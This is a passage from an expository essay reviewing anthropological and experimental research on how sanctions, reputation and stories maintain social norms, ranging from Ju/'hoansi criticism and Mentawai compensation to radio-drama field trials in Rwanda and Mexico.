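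Criticism ranged from mockery to violence. In 22 per cent of the critical conversations, people mocked the offender, joked about him or acted out his failings, usually to deflate someone who was behaving like a "big shot". Another 41 per cent were plain complaints and 35 per cent were harsh criticism. The remaining 2 per cent, four cases, involved violence.

People often started with jokes and became harsher if the offender ignored the jokes. When two men kept showing off, others joked about it at first, then criticised them angrily over the following days. People refused to share meat with one of the men, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other man slaughtered one of his few cows and shared out the meat. In a more serious case, a village stopped sharing with a family because of the wife's drinking and affairs and the children's behaviour, and the family moved away. When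 the wife died a few years later, the village took her husband and children back.

Most criticism had little visible effect. In 39 per cent of cases the target showed no reaction, though Wiessner estimates that about a third of those people later changed their behaviour. In another 13 per cent the target made amends or considered it. At best, about a quarter of the cases led to better conduct. This figure may understate the effect of criticism, because her notes cover only the times when somebody gave cause for complaint. They would not include a hunter who shared his meat because he feared what people would say, so we cannot tell from them how much bad behaviour the prospect of criticism prevented.

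Lazy and stingy people accounted for only 14 per cent of the issues, though they should attract much of the criticism if it exists to deter free-riders. Troublemaking, showing off, drunkenness, sexual misconduct and neglect of relatives together drew more criticism. People mostly left the lazy alone but thought little of them, and lazy people had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. For this kind of free-riding, reputation seems to have mattered more than open punishment.

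Critics also ran fairly little risk. Of 124 cases in which a group punished someone, 11 had bad consequences for the punishers, such as months of tension or a halt to sharing. Anybody could criticise, which spread the risk. In two thirds of the group cases at least one person present stayed out of it, sometimes so that the offender would have enough friends left to remain in camp. Nobody punished them for staying out, and Wiessner had never seen that happen in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. Boyd and Richerson's model, in which people who fail to punish are themselves punished, therefore does not explain why the Ju/'hoansi criticised offenders.

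### Warriors, fines and executions

The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, provide the best field evidence that punishment can hold large groups together. They raid neighbouring peoples for livestock, and a man who hangs back can share in the benefits while others risk death. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examines 88 recent raids. The raiding parties numbered several hundred men, most of whom were neither related nor in daily contact, so kinship and everyday favours could not easily explain why they fought.

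Some Turkana raiders deserted or acted as cowards, and their communities punished them. Arizona State University's *Turkana people* mentions fines and beatings. Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment accounts for at least part of the cooperation. Their evidence comes from nomadic men. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew's team recruited them in a town near the border because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous to work in. Mathew could learn from them who went on a raid and what happened to deserters, but she could not compare the Turkana with similar herders who did not punish deserters.

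The Turkana may also have solved the second-order problem. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked Turkana people about imaginary cases. They disapproved of people who failed to punish, or who punished irresponsibly, and wanted them to suffer for it. These responses are closer to Boyd and Richerson's model than anything Wiessner saw, although a person who condemns a character in an imaginary case has not yet given up or risked anything to punish a neighbour.

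Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, searched ethnographic documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of rules about food and religion.

| Kind of punishment | Share of societies with evidence of it | Where it was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 38% | Societies that rely more on hunting (moderate evidence) |
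| Material, such as fines | 35% | Societies that store food |
| Execution | 34% | Societies with social classes (moderate evidence) |
| Damage to reputation | 25% | Egalitarian societies and those that do not store food |

It makes sense that people who store food also levy fines, since they have something that can be taken. Contrary to their prediction, Garfield and colleagues found that a bad reputation did less harm in unequal societies with denser social networks.

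The percentages are probably too low. Longer documents were more likely to mention each kind of punishment, which suggests that shorter ones left some out. Gossip and ridicule may be especially easy to overlook, because an ethnographer who would certainly report an execution might not think of a sneer as a punishment. We also can't tell from the survey whether punishment made people behave better. Related societies in the survey were not much more alike in how they punished than unrelated ones, so customs of punishment seem to change quickly. Some folktales, by contrast, may have lasted for thousands of years. If both findings are right, a tale about a thief can easily outlast the penalty for theft that was in force when it was first told.

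### Punishing offenders or repairing relationships

Researchers who agree that sanctions matter still disagree about which ones keep norms in force. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that experiments like Fehr and Gächter's show that people will pay to punish, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In reports on small societies, he found little sign that individuals risked or gave up much to punish on the group's behalf. People relied on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, or acted together so that no one took much of a risk. The Ju/'hoansi mostly fit this description, but Wiessner thinks her cases lend some support to altruistic punishment, because people sometimes took risks over matters in which they had little personal stake.

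Fitouchi and Singh go further. They propose that penalties serve to repair relations between the offender and the victim, and they question whether enforcing norms is the main purpose. Suppose one man steals another's pig. The victim has lost a pig and has reason to expect more thefts, so he wants to break off relations or take revenge. Revenge may start a feud, which would hurt both families. A payment worth more than the pig lets the two men go on dealing with each other. This would explain why so many societies give the penalty to the victim, when burning the thief's property would deter theft just as well.

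Their evidence includes a study of the Mentawai, who grow sago and raise pigs on an Indonesian island. Singh interviewed 95 people there in 2017 and, with the anthropologist Zachary Garfield, analysed 302 offences. Most led to a payment called *tulou*, made up of a replacement and a penalty that by custom total twice the value of what the victim lost. Outsiders never punished the offender or demanded payment for the victim in these cases, but they often acted as mediators. Payment was less likely within a clan than between clans, which fits the idea that people pay to save relationships that might otherwise break down.

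In one case, a man's deer trap killed the only cow in the area. The owner asked for a ruinous payment that included two cows and a chainsaw. Two local officials guided the discussion for two and a half hours while about thirty people watched. The owner's eldest son dropped the demand for the chainsaw and one of the cows, saying he wanted good relations. The trapper's clan agreed to hand over pigs, trees, gardens and cooking pans, and to save up for a cow.

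Mentawai people share food widely, an important kind of cooperation, yet they almost never demand payment (*tulou*) from someone who fails to share. Something else must keep that norm going, perhaps the wish to receive food in return.

The Turkana and the Mentawai may differ because a deserter lets down every man on the raid, while a pig thief mainly harms the pig's owner. Records of the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains, support this explanation. Fitouchi and Singh classified 91 offences that elderly Kiowa had described to an anthropologist in 1935. Third parties punished or credibly threatened the offender in 7 of the 22 cases that endangered the whole tribe, such as treason or disturbing the peace, but in only 1 of the 69 private disputes. They stepped in to calm or settle matters in 37 per cent of all cases.

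The Kiowa do not fit the theory in every respect. Fitouchi and Singh had expected people to prefer compensation to simply hurting the offender, but victims or their families received compensation after 25 per cent of offences, while 46 per cent led to retaliation that benefited nobody, such as destroying the offender's property or killing him. However, the figures rely on old people's memories of life before 1875, and the speakers may have remembered dramatic revenge better than quiet settlements.

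The Enga of Papua New Guinea can choose between the two approaches because they have both formal Western-style courts, with police and prisons, and village courts, where local leaders settle disputes in the open air. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) analyses 333 village cases about marriage, property, land and assault. The magistrates never called the police or recommended prison. They usually ordered compensation, in line with an Enga saying, "You need a person", which means that everyone has something to offer. A community that punishes an offender may lose a useful member, and the victim still gets nothing back.

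Outsiders took part by helping offenders pay. In 27 of the 42 cases Wiessner followed up, the victim received more than the court had ordered. Distant relatives and non-kin made up 39 per cent of the main helpers. Some wanted to build a reputation as problem-solvers or return an earlier favour, and others wanted the trouble to end. In three cases nobody helped, because the offender was stingy or uncooperative, or had offended before.

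Compensation alone is a weak deterrent. If a thief only has to return the value of what he took, he comes out ahead on average unless someone catches him every time. If he has to pay double, as among the Mentawai, stealing stops being profitable once his chance of having to pay is better than even. Enga magistrates avoid adding a penalty in property cases for fear of seeming biased, so an Enga thief is probably deterred by the public hearing and by knowing that fewer people will help him pay next time. Repairing relationships and enforcing norms are hard to separate here, because a person who keeps offending eventually has no relationships left to repair.

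### What sanctions leave for stories to do

Punishment and reputation both depend on people agreeing about what counts as an offence. Among the Ju/'hoansi, 6 per cent of criticisms came from jealousy of someone's possessions, and other people eventually told the complainers to be quiet. People were also reluctant to take sides when someone accused a relative of neglect, because they "do not know their hearts". A rule such as "share your meat" leaves open whether a man may hold some back for a sick child. A story can show a case that everyone condemns and another that everyone excuses. It could also show that turning away a known cheat is not itself cheating, a distinction that players in the gossip experiment made only partly.

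Stories might also deter people by changing the penalty they expect. A child who hears how the dove killed the thieving Koio learns that theft is dangerous without anyone having to punish a thief that day. The lesson would probably fade if thieves in the camp always got away with it. If norms depend mainly on sanctions, a story should have little lasting effect on free-riders unless somebody is prepared to punish them.

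Talk may matter more to the people who punish, because they often need to act together. In Baum and Richerson's second experiment, a single returning student who urged the group to punish had no effect on the newcomers. When two did so, the share of newcomers who punished rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The returning students gave plain advice, but a well-known story about how a village dealt with a bully could give people the same confidence that others would join in.

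A story can also persuade people to be lenient. In one Enga hearing, a woman wanted to divorce a young man who drank, smoked marijuana and neglected his family. A leader in the crowd told the young man that he too had lost his father early, and that a person could still go on and succeed in life. The leader then put down 160 kina of his own money to compensate the wife and give the young man another chance.

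## The view that stories are entertainment, signals or tools of influence

A story can spread widely without helping people cooperate. People may retell it because it is gripping, because liking it makes them look good, or because it gets others to do what the teller wants. Researchers who favour these explanations accept that stories are full of norms, but doubt that keeping groups cooperating is the reason people tell so many of them.

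### Why audiences like kind heroes

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker compared the arts to cheesecake. People evolved a taste for ripe fruit and fatty food, and cheesecake appeals to them because it combines sweetness and fat in concentrated form. On this by-product account, stories please us by exercising abilities that evolved for other purposes. Pinker allowed that fiction can also prepare people for predicaments they may face.

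Manvir Singh develops a similar idea in *The sympathetic plot, its psychological origins* (2021). Scholars who compared stories from many societies have repeatedly found much the same plot, in which someone with a goal overcomes obstacles and wins a reward. Singh calls this the sympathetic plot and describes it as a technology for entertainment. The obstacles interest us because we are built to learn how people solve problems. The hero, often an orphan, is someone we would want as a partner and has a goal we think is justified. When he succeeds, we feel the joy we would feel for a friend.

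If Singh is right, heroes would be kind and fair even if no listener ever became kinder. Smith and colleagues took the large share of forager tales with social content as support for their view, but we would then expect about the same from good entertainers. The two explanations differ on which virtues heroes should have. Storytellers who want sympathy for their heroes should give them the qualities people everywhere look for in a friend, while stories that coordinate local norms should vary with those norms. The contrast between egalitarian forager tales and Bantu tales that support the leader favours the norm-spreading view on this point.

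Defenders of that view can also accept most of what Singh says, since a dull story would spread no norms. *The Cognitive Foundations of Fictional Stories* argues that storytellers mainly want to catch attention, so audiences' preferences limit which stories exist. Defenders who accept this must also grant that stories would do little to spread a norm that makes a poor plot, such as waiting one's turn, however useful the norm was.

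### What survives retelling

Psychologists use transmission chains, a laboratory version of broken telephone, to study which parts of a story survive retelling. One person reads a story and rewrites it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Small differences in what people remember compound with each retelling. If each teller has a 90 per cent chance of passing on a frightening detail and an 80 per cent chance of passing on a neutral one, the frightening detail has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten retellings and the neutral one has an 11 per cent chance.

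In *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022), Acerbi ran 360 chains of three people each, who passed on short texts in two versions that differed by a single detail. People passed on more of a text if it contained something negative or a threat. Disgust made no difference. For example, a report of a hospital outbreak lasted no better when the cause was contaminated faeces than when it was touch. Acerbi then asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the texts online. They again preferred the negative version, but not the threatening one, so what spreads depends partly on whether people have to remember it. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (2025) describes an experiment in which events that could have been good or bad became bad as people passed the story on.

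Acerbi did not test moral content, but Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues did in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021). They used a single retelling instead of a chain. They had a professional author write two creation stories of about 850 words each, modelled on real ones. After hearing a story and playing a five-minute memory game, 163 people in Britain and the United States retold it aloud.

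| Kind of content | Share recalled, or effect on recall |
|---|---|
| All statements in the stories | 14.3% recalled |
| Statements about acceptable behaviour and norms | 6.6% recalled, the lowest of any kind |
| Creatures that defy biology | 33.9% recalled, the highest of any kind |
| Survival information | Odds of recall 1.86 times as high |
| Storyteller with a prestigious accent | Odds of recall 1.16 times as high |

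The figure for moral statements overstates how much moral content hurt recall. Once Berl and colleagues accounted for differences between individual statements and between listeners, moral content had no significant effect on recall. Still, a storyteller who wants listeners to remember the moral can't count on its being especially memorable, whereas social interactions and negative emotion both improved recall.

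Defenders of the norm-spreading view can reasonably reply that a tale can convey a norm through its events, without anybody stating it. Someone who forgets the sentence "hunters must share" may well remember that the thieving bird died on a row of stakes. Ju/'hoansi storytellers, who did not moralise by the fire, seem to have relied on this. Children in a camp also hear the same tales many times, from people who can correct their mistakes, and none of these experiments reproduced those conditions.

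### Taste in stories as a signal

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people reveal something about themselves through what they like in stories. In *Beware Covert War Morality Tales*, he writes that religion and fiction both "serve to reassure our associates that we will be nice". Someone who cheers for the right hero shows that he knows who counts as a hero. Someone with no interest in stories may seem too aware of how easily people get away with bad behavior. Hanson concludes that people have a reason to enjoy stories and to believe the world is more just than it is, because others will like them better for it.

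Hanson cites a study of 201 nineteenth-century British novels. Their antagonists were selfish and unfriendly but also undisciplined, emotionally unstable and dull, while the protagonists were agreeable, conscientious and calm. He also counts the Agta findings as confirmation.

Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022) point out in *Explaining costly religious practices* that where interests conflict, a signal stays reliable only if sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality in question and not for those who lack it. For example, finishing a hard degree while working full time is easier for a diligent applicant than for a lazy one. But a swindler can applaud a virtuous hero as easily as anyone else. Hanson's best answer to this problem may be the delusion he describes. A person who has come to believe that cheats get caught is a safer partner, and pretending to believe it for years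 might be hard.

If Hanson is right, adults who learned the norms long ago should keep consuming moral tales and care who sees them do it, whereas if stories mainly teach norms, their most important audience is children and newcomers. Hanson also notes that tales of good people at war with evil ones have kept nearly all their popularity while actual war has declined greatly. He takes this as a sign that people want to look ready to fight a just war even when they are less willing to fight one. It is hard to see what present-day task such stories help people coordinate, but they may simply be exciting. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Hanson quotes, suggests that storytellers took a long time to get the good-versus-evil formula right and that it then displaced its rivals.

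People who think stories spread norms can accept much of this. When a whole camp laughs at a boastful hunter in a tale, their disapproval of boasting becomes common knowledge. Hanson's signals would then help stories coordinate people, whatever each listener's motive for laughing.

### Stories that serve the teller

People can gain by persuading others to behave well, whether or not they do so themselves. *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* (Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain belief in moralising gods, who punish people for how they treat one another. People want their neighbours to be honest, doubt that they are, and think fear of a god would make them cheat less. They therefore have a reason to profess the belief and urge it on everyone else.

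The kind of religion that results depends on who is trying to control whom. Powerful people who want obedience or tribute may promote a god who punishes disobedience. Fitouchi and colleagues call such religions extractive. If everybody polices everybody, the god protects arrangements that benefit all. In some religions, belief itself becomes a moral duty, because the threat of divine punishment cannot restrain an unbeliever.

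Fitouchi and Singh (2022), in *Supernatural punishment beliefs as cognitively compelling tools of social control*, suggest that the targets accept these beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. The beliefs seem to explain misfortune and fit a common intuition that bad deeds come back on the doer. They also contain a threat, which Acerbi's chains suggest would make them easier to remember. Holding them also makes a person look more trustworthy.

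This account can be tested by looking at what sustains these religious beliefs. Fitouchi and colleagues expect people to endorse them for as long as they think others need the threat, whether or not it works. They explain the decline of such religions in modern societies by people seeing less need for the threat. If the beliefs instead spread because they help groups cooperate, they must actually improve cooperation.

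### Gods who see everything

Stories about moralising gods are a good test case because they include a punishment for breaking the norms they teach. Psychologists and anthropologists including Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich have argued that belief in powerful, watchful gods helped societies grow far beyond the size at which people can keep track of one another. They argue that groups with such beliefs cooperated better and so grew, conquered others or attracted imitators. They regard this as one of several causes of large-scale cooperation.

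Such a god could deter free-riders whom human punishers cannot. When offenders usually escape, the fine needed to deter them can be more than they own, but a god who sends disease or damnation can threaten a punishment of any severity. The second-order free-rider problem also disappears, provided that people believe, because no human has to take on the burden of punishing.

Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, analysed games played at 15 sites, from Hadza camps in Tanzania to towns in Brazil. In one game, a player sat alone with 30 coins and two cups, one for the player and one for a stranger who lived far away and believed in the same god. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and then rolled a die to determine whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Nobody could catch a player cheating, but an honest player would put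 about 15 coins in each cup.

An earlier analysis of these games by Martin Lang and others found that people who rated their god as more punishing and better informed were somewhat fairer to distant believers. The association was small but robust. Bendixen and colleagues asked whether what the god cared about also mattered. They had people list whatever angered their god and counted how many answers concerned harm or benefit to others. At four sites, people who listed only moral offences were about 5 percentage points more likely to give a coin to the distant believer, although the data were also consistent with little or no effect. Elsewhere there was no clear difference. The results were similar when they counted only offences related to sharing and exchange.

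A god's watchfulness seems to matter more than his stated morals. This is a problem for the idea that stories work by teaching listeners the content of a norm. It also fits only loosely with the view that gods are tools of control, since that view doesn't require the threat to have any effect. The players came with their own beliefs, so those who believe in watchful gods may have been fairer for some other reason.

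*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* describes an experiment with a people Turnbull had made famous for selfishness. Participants gave significantly more than a control group when they were told that the recipient was needy and were also reminded of supernatural punishment. Neither message had a significant effect alone. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a sanction in a story works best when it supports a norm people already apply to the situation.

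Defenders of the norm-spreading view can argue that giving coins to a stranger may have little to do with what a particular god is believed to disapprove of. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* (2025) notes that supernatural beliefs can enforce rules as narrow as how people divide one kind of food. Singh and others have described such a belief among the Mentawai, who think a water spirit makes people ill if they fail to share meat. The belief may help explain why the Mentawai share meat without demanding payment from those who don't.

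### The retracted paper

In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* that seemed to refute the idea that gods made large societies possible. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, and reported that moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, traced this result to gaps in the data. The databank had no information on moralising gods for 61 per cent of the data points, mostly from societies of under a million people, and Whitehouse's team had entered these as societies without such gods. If a people worshipped a punishing god for 500 years before adopting writing, this method could make the god seem to appear only when writing did. When Beheim and colleagues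 left out the missing values or estimated them by standard methods, the order reversed and the gods came first. Henrich was one of these critics, so the dispute was also between a proponent of the theory and its opponents.

The authors withdrew the paper in July 2021, according to a note later added to Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019). In the retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reprinted, they accepted that they had mishandled the unknown values but maintained that better data still strongly supported their conclusions. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to their not saying how much data was missing.

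Whitehouse and colleagues published their corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, in June 2022. With a larger databank and a more direct test of causes, they again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralising gods, and that these gods did not contribute to the increases.

The findings still depend heavily on how researchers fill gaps in the data. Bendixen and colleagues note that ethnographers often find beliefs in supernatural punishment for moral offences in small societies, even though databases tend to show none there. If such beliefs were common long before cities, the late arrival of moralising gods is partly an illusion. But beliefs that widespread could not by themselves explain why only some societies grew large.

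### Teachers who act on what they teach

Listeners know that tellers may be lying, which is a problem for every view of stories. Henrich has also proposed an answer to this problem. He argues that people evolved to discount what others say unless they also do something that a person who didn't believe it would have too much to lose by doing. He calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. In his example, someone who says that a blue mushroom is good to eat becomes much more convincing by eating one.

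Brusse and colleagues use church collections to distinguish credibility-enhancing displays from signals. When a gift works as a signal, the congregation sees that the giver is committed to them and treats him better in return. A gift can also work as a credibility-enhancing display by persuading onlookers that the giver really expects a reward in heaven. That makes the belief easier for them to adopt, and once they hold it they have a reason to give too. Both processes can operate at once. Singh and Henrich studied how people in a traditional Indonesian population regarded religious leaders who practised self-denial, and the results were consistent with both.

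Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, looked for the effect in a survey covering 43 countries and regions. Among 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981, people were more likely to believe in God if their parents had attended services weekly, or if they lived where many older people took part in religious activities every week. Devout parents also talk about God more, which could explain the result for parents, but Ishii and Watanabe cite an earlier study in which parents' actions predicted belief even after accounting for how much people had taught or talked about religion.

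This implies that a tale about generosity should have little effect when a stingy man tells it. Smith and colleagues emphasised a tale's content and the fact that everyone hears it together, neither of which depends on how the teller behaves. They could reply that a tale's effect is hard to separate from the teller's behaviour in an Agta camp, because everyone knows whether the storyteller shares his fish. That reply is fair for camps but weaker for books and films, whose audiences seldom know how the author treats his neighbours.

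### What stories leave out

Even honest storytellers choose what is worth telling. The MIT Press Reader's *How Stories Help Us Make Sense of the World* observes that everyday stories almost always centre on some departure from the normal course of life, and that telling a story about something marks it as unusual. Listeners can infer the norm from these exceptions, but not how often people break it.

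Stories can overrepresent people who break norms. Suppose hunters in a camp share their meat 99 times out of 100, but people are 50 times as likely to tell a story about a hunter who hid his meat as about one who shared it. About a third of the stories about meat will then concern a hoarder. The proportion would rise further with retelling if people remember the bad parts best, or if a storyteller wanted to frighten his neighbours into sharing. The hoarders will also be unusually easy to recognise, because stories, as Hanson predicts in *Legible Forager Stories*, make characters' attitudes to norms much plainer than they are in life, where a cheat usually tries to look like everyone else.

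A society's stories are therefore a biased sample of its conduct, with too many villains and violations and very little of the routine compliance that makes up most of social life. In Bicchieri's terms, tales of punished hoarders are a good basis for normative expectations, which concern what people approve or disapprove of, but a poor one for empirical expectations, which concern what people do. Listeners can correct their empirical expectations by watching their neighbours share. Someone who knew people only through stories would find it harder to tell how rare hoarders are, and a language model is in a similar position because it learns about people largely from text.

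## What experiments show about stories and human conduct

Agta camps with better storytellers shared more rice, but the sharing may have come first, or something else may have produced both. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears a story. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything except what they heard, so a later difference in what they think or do is probably due to the story.

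The rival views predict different results. If stories help people coordinate, listeners should revise what they expect of others, mainly when they know that others heard the same story. If people follow norms mainly because of sanctions, a story should change conduct only when it changes the penalty people expect. If stories are tools of influence, they should change listeners' own views, even when each person listens alone. If stories mainly entertain, people may enjoy a story thoroughly without changing their behavior.

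### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. About three quarters of the Tutsi died within three months. Ten years later, the organisation La Benevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested whether it worked.

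She matched 12 communities into six similar pairs and drew lots to decide which community in each pair would hear *Musekeweya* and which would hear a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo, bought drinks and played four 20-minute episodes to the group. Both sets of communities had gatherings and a drama to follow, so only the content differed.

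In *Musekeweya*, two villages quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement against the leaders who want war. Other characters, such as a wise man who explains where violence comes from, give short lectures.

The lectures had almost no effect. After a year, the two groups answered much the same on whether violence builds up gradually and whether bystanders share the blame. The reconciliation listeners were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover, and in discussions they blamed violence on "evil people" more often (17.4 per cent against 4.9), both contrary to what the programme taught. The participants had lived through the genocide and had their own views about it, and one said that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

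Their answers about how people should behave did change. After a year of *Musekeweya*, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling his children to marry within their own group had about a 40 per cent chance. *Musekeweya* listeners were also more likely to say that people should talk about painful experiences and speak up when they disagree.

Paluck measured behaviour at the farewell party. She gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and let the group decide how to share them, while two researchers took notes. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority and everyone agreed, but in the reconciliation groups somebody usually objected. Across the six pairs, Paluck's team counted seven dissenting opinions in the reconciliation groups and one in the health groups. Comments about the group's ability to cooperate also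 split seven to one.

This is good evidence because people thought they were off the record and cared about the stereo. But there were only six pairs, and on each measure two of them tied. If the drama made no difference, the reconciliation group would still come out ahead in all four remaining pairs one time in sixteen. Paluck puts the chance of finding both differences, if the drama had no effect, at 2 per cent.

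Most of her questions asked participants what they advised their own children or what they thought one should do. In Bicchieri's terms, the answers are personal views rather than expectations about others, though the results are often described as a change in perceived norms. Both groups agreed to the same extent with the one statement plainly about others, "There is mistrust in my community".

The group discussions give better evidence of changed expectations. In the reconciliation groups, 27 per cent of comments described mixed marriages as an example that changes how families and neighbours think, compared with 5.7 per cent in the health groups. Health listeners, who had privately admitted that there was mistrust in their community, often denied it in front of their neighbours. Reconciliation listeners rarely denied it, perhaps because they expected their neighbours to tolerate people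 speaking frankly.

Everyone in the experiment listened in groups, so Paluck could not separate the effect of the story from that of hearing it together. She points out that people in groups "also become aware of other people's awareness" of the ideas in a programme. The listeners also gained a shared vocabulary. Some nicknamed accused killers after the story's villain, a sanction that takes little effort but works only if everybody knows the story.

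### Heard at home or over the loudspeaker

Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate these two effects in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. He and a local organisation produced an hour-long audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town hall has a loudspeaker, but slopes keep the sound from reaching some houses.

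Arias invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's reach to hear the soap opera together in the cafeteria beside the town hall. Their neighbours could hear the same broadcast from home. Randomly chosen households beyond the loudspeaker's reach received the soap opera on a CD, presented as an exclusive preview, and the other households there received nothing. Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households.

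The table compares each group with the people who received nothing. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person, and the others are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Outcome | Invited to the meeting | Loudspeaker only | CD at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | 0.64* | 0.40* | −0.13 |
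| Says such violence happens in the town | 0.29 | 0.45* | −0.08 |
| Expects less of it from the next generation | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Would intervene or call the police | 14* | 12* | −1 |
| Would teach children to share housework equally | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Signed a petition for a women's support group | 18* | 6 | 2 |

If the soap opera worked by persuading individuals, the CD should have worked too. It had the same plot and lines, including statements that the people of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. CD households were also more likely to have heard it, since all of them returned a questionnaire about it, while only about a quarter of the households invited to the meeting attended, although others could listen from home. But the CD listeners had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it as well.

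That knowledge could matter to a neighbor who hears a man beating his wife. The neighbor may look like a meddler and make an enemy if he intervenes alone, but he can expect support if he thinks the whole street now regards the beating as wrong. Unlike a CD played in one home, a public broadcast can make that disapproval common knowledge.

But hills, rather than random assignment, determined which houses the loudspeaker reached, so the comparison between public and private listening is also a comparison between two parts of town. Arias found that households in the two areas were similar, and his results held up when he looked only at homes within 300 metres of the town hall. People in the two areas could still have differed in ways he did not measure. His fully randomised comparisons provide less evidence about common knowledge. The CD did no better than no intervention, and the meeting did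 only somewhat better than the loudspeaker alone.

Private listening might also have an effect too small for this study to detect. The CD's estimated effect on an index of all six outcomes is −0.05 standard deviations, but the data are consistent with effects from about −0.44 to 0.34. The top of that range equals the estimated effect of the meeting. CD listeners had also been asked to rate the programme, which may have made them listen more critically.

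One Saturday evening in one town, Quialana, cannot show how often this happens. The broadcast was the first time anyone had used the loudspeaker for entertainment, which made it an event in itself. People may also have talked about it afterwards, and those conversations could have changed their minds even without common knowledge. Nobody measured actual violence. Kumar's policy summary in *How Media Influence Social Norms* recommends giving public delivery more weight than private delivery in information campaigns. That is a reasonable bet, but the Quialana broadcast alone is weak evidence for it.

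The results also fit the view that sanctions keep norms in force. A person who knows that everyone heard the broadcast may condemn violence because he fears what they will think of him if he doesn't. The effects of common knowledge and reputation are hard to separate here, since people need to agree on what is shameful before they can shame anyone.

People invited to the public meeting were also clearly less hopeful about the next generation than the CD group, by 0.42 to 0.48 standard deviations, although the difference from untreated households could be chance. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made it common knowledge that violence was widespread, or that people may have expected a backlash from men. We would expect the first effect if stories overrepresent people who break norms. A story about a violent husband can strengthen both the belief that neighbours condemn violence and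 the belief that many of them commit it.

### What many trials show on average

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 people. The stories were films, television programmes and audio dramas, and the studies came from searches covering 2009 to 2020. The table shows average effects, in standard deviations, compared with no message or an unrelated one.

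| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |

Rahmani and colleagues found that stories changed beliefs but hardly changed perceived norms, and they say the claim that stories work mainly through norms needs more evidence. This is nearly the reverse of what Paluck and Arias concluded. But the evidence on norms from Rahmani and colleagues is thin, because only eight studies measured them and the interval for the effect is wide enough to include one as large as the effect on attitudes.

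Differences in the kind of study may explain much of the disagreement. About half the findings came from laboratories, and 42 of the 57 papers came from the United States. A student who watches a clip in a laboratory learns nothing about what her neighbours have seen, so under the coordination view, her expectations of them should not change much. She may also have no firm opinion about the subject, unlike a Rwandan asked how genocide begins.

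Stories had a smaller average effect in field studies (0.11) than in laboratory studies (0.32), and the effect in the field could be zero. The field figure deserves more weight as a guide to what stories do in ordinary life. *Efficacy of Radio Entertainment Education in promoting health behavior*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, also found small effects on knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

A large field trial in Uganda helps show how a story might change conduct. Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper showed short video dramas about violence against women during film screenings in randomly chosen villages. About 10,000 people took part in the wider experiment, which also included videos on other subjects. Eight months later, women in the villages that saw the dramas reported 25 per cent less violence, according to Think Global Health's *Netflix's Adolescence*. Villagers were more willing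 to report violence, though they had not become less tolerant of it in principle. This supports the sanctions view, because the dramas seem to have worked by making violent men more likely to face consequences.

The other trial used *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV. J-PAL reports a sample of 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations in southern Nigeria. Some watched only the drama. Others also saw clips about what viewers elsewhere believed, or could bring friends. The economists who ran the trial found that viewers were about twice as likely as the comparison group to get tested for HIV, but the added social information made no significant difference. They concluded that the drama had influenced people mainly as individuals. A person can get tested alone and in private, so coordination should matter less for testing than for confronting a violent neighbour.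 The screenings were also already public, so the clips may have had little to add.

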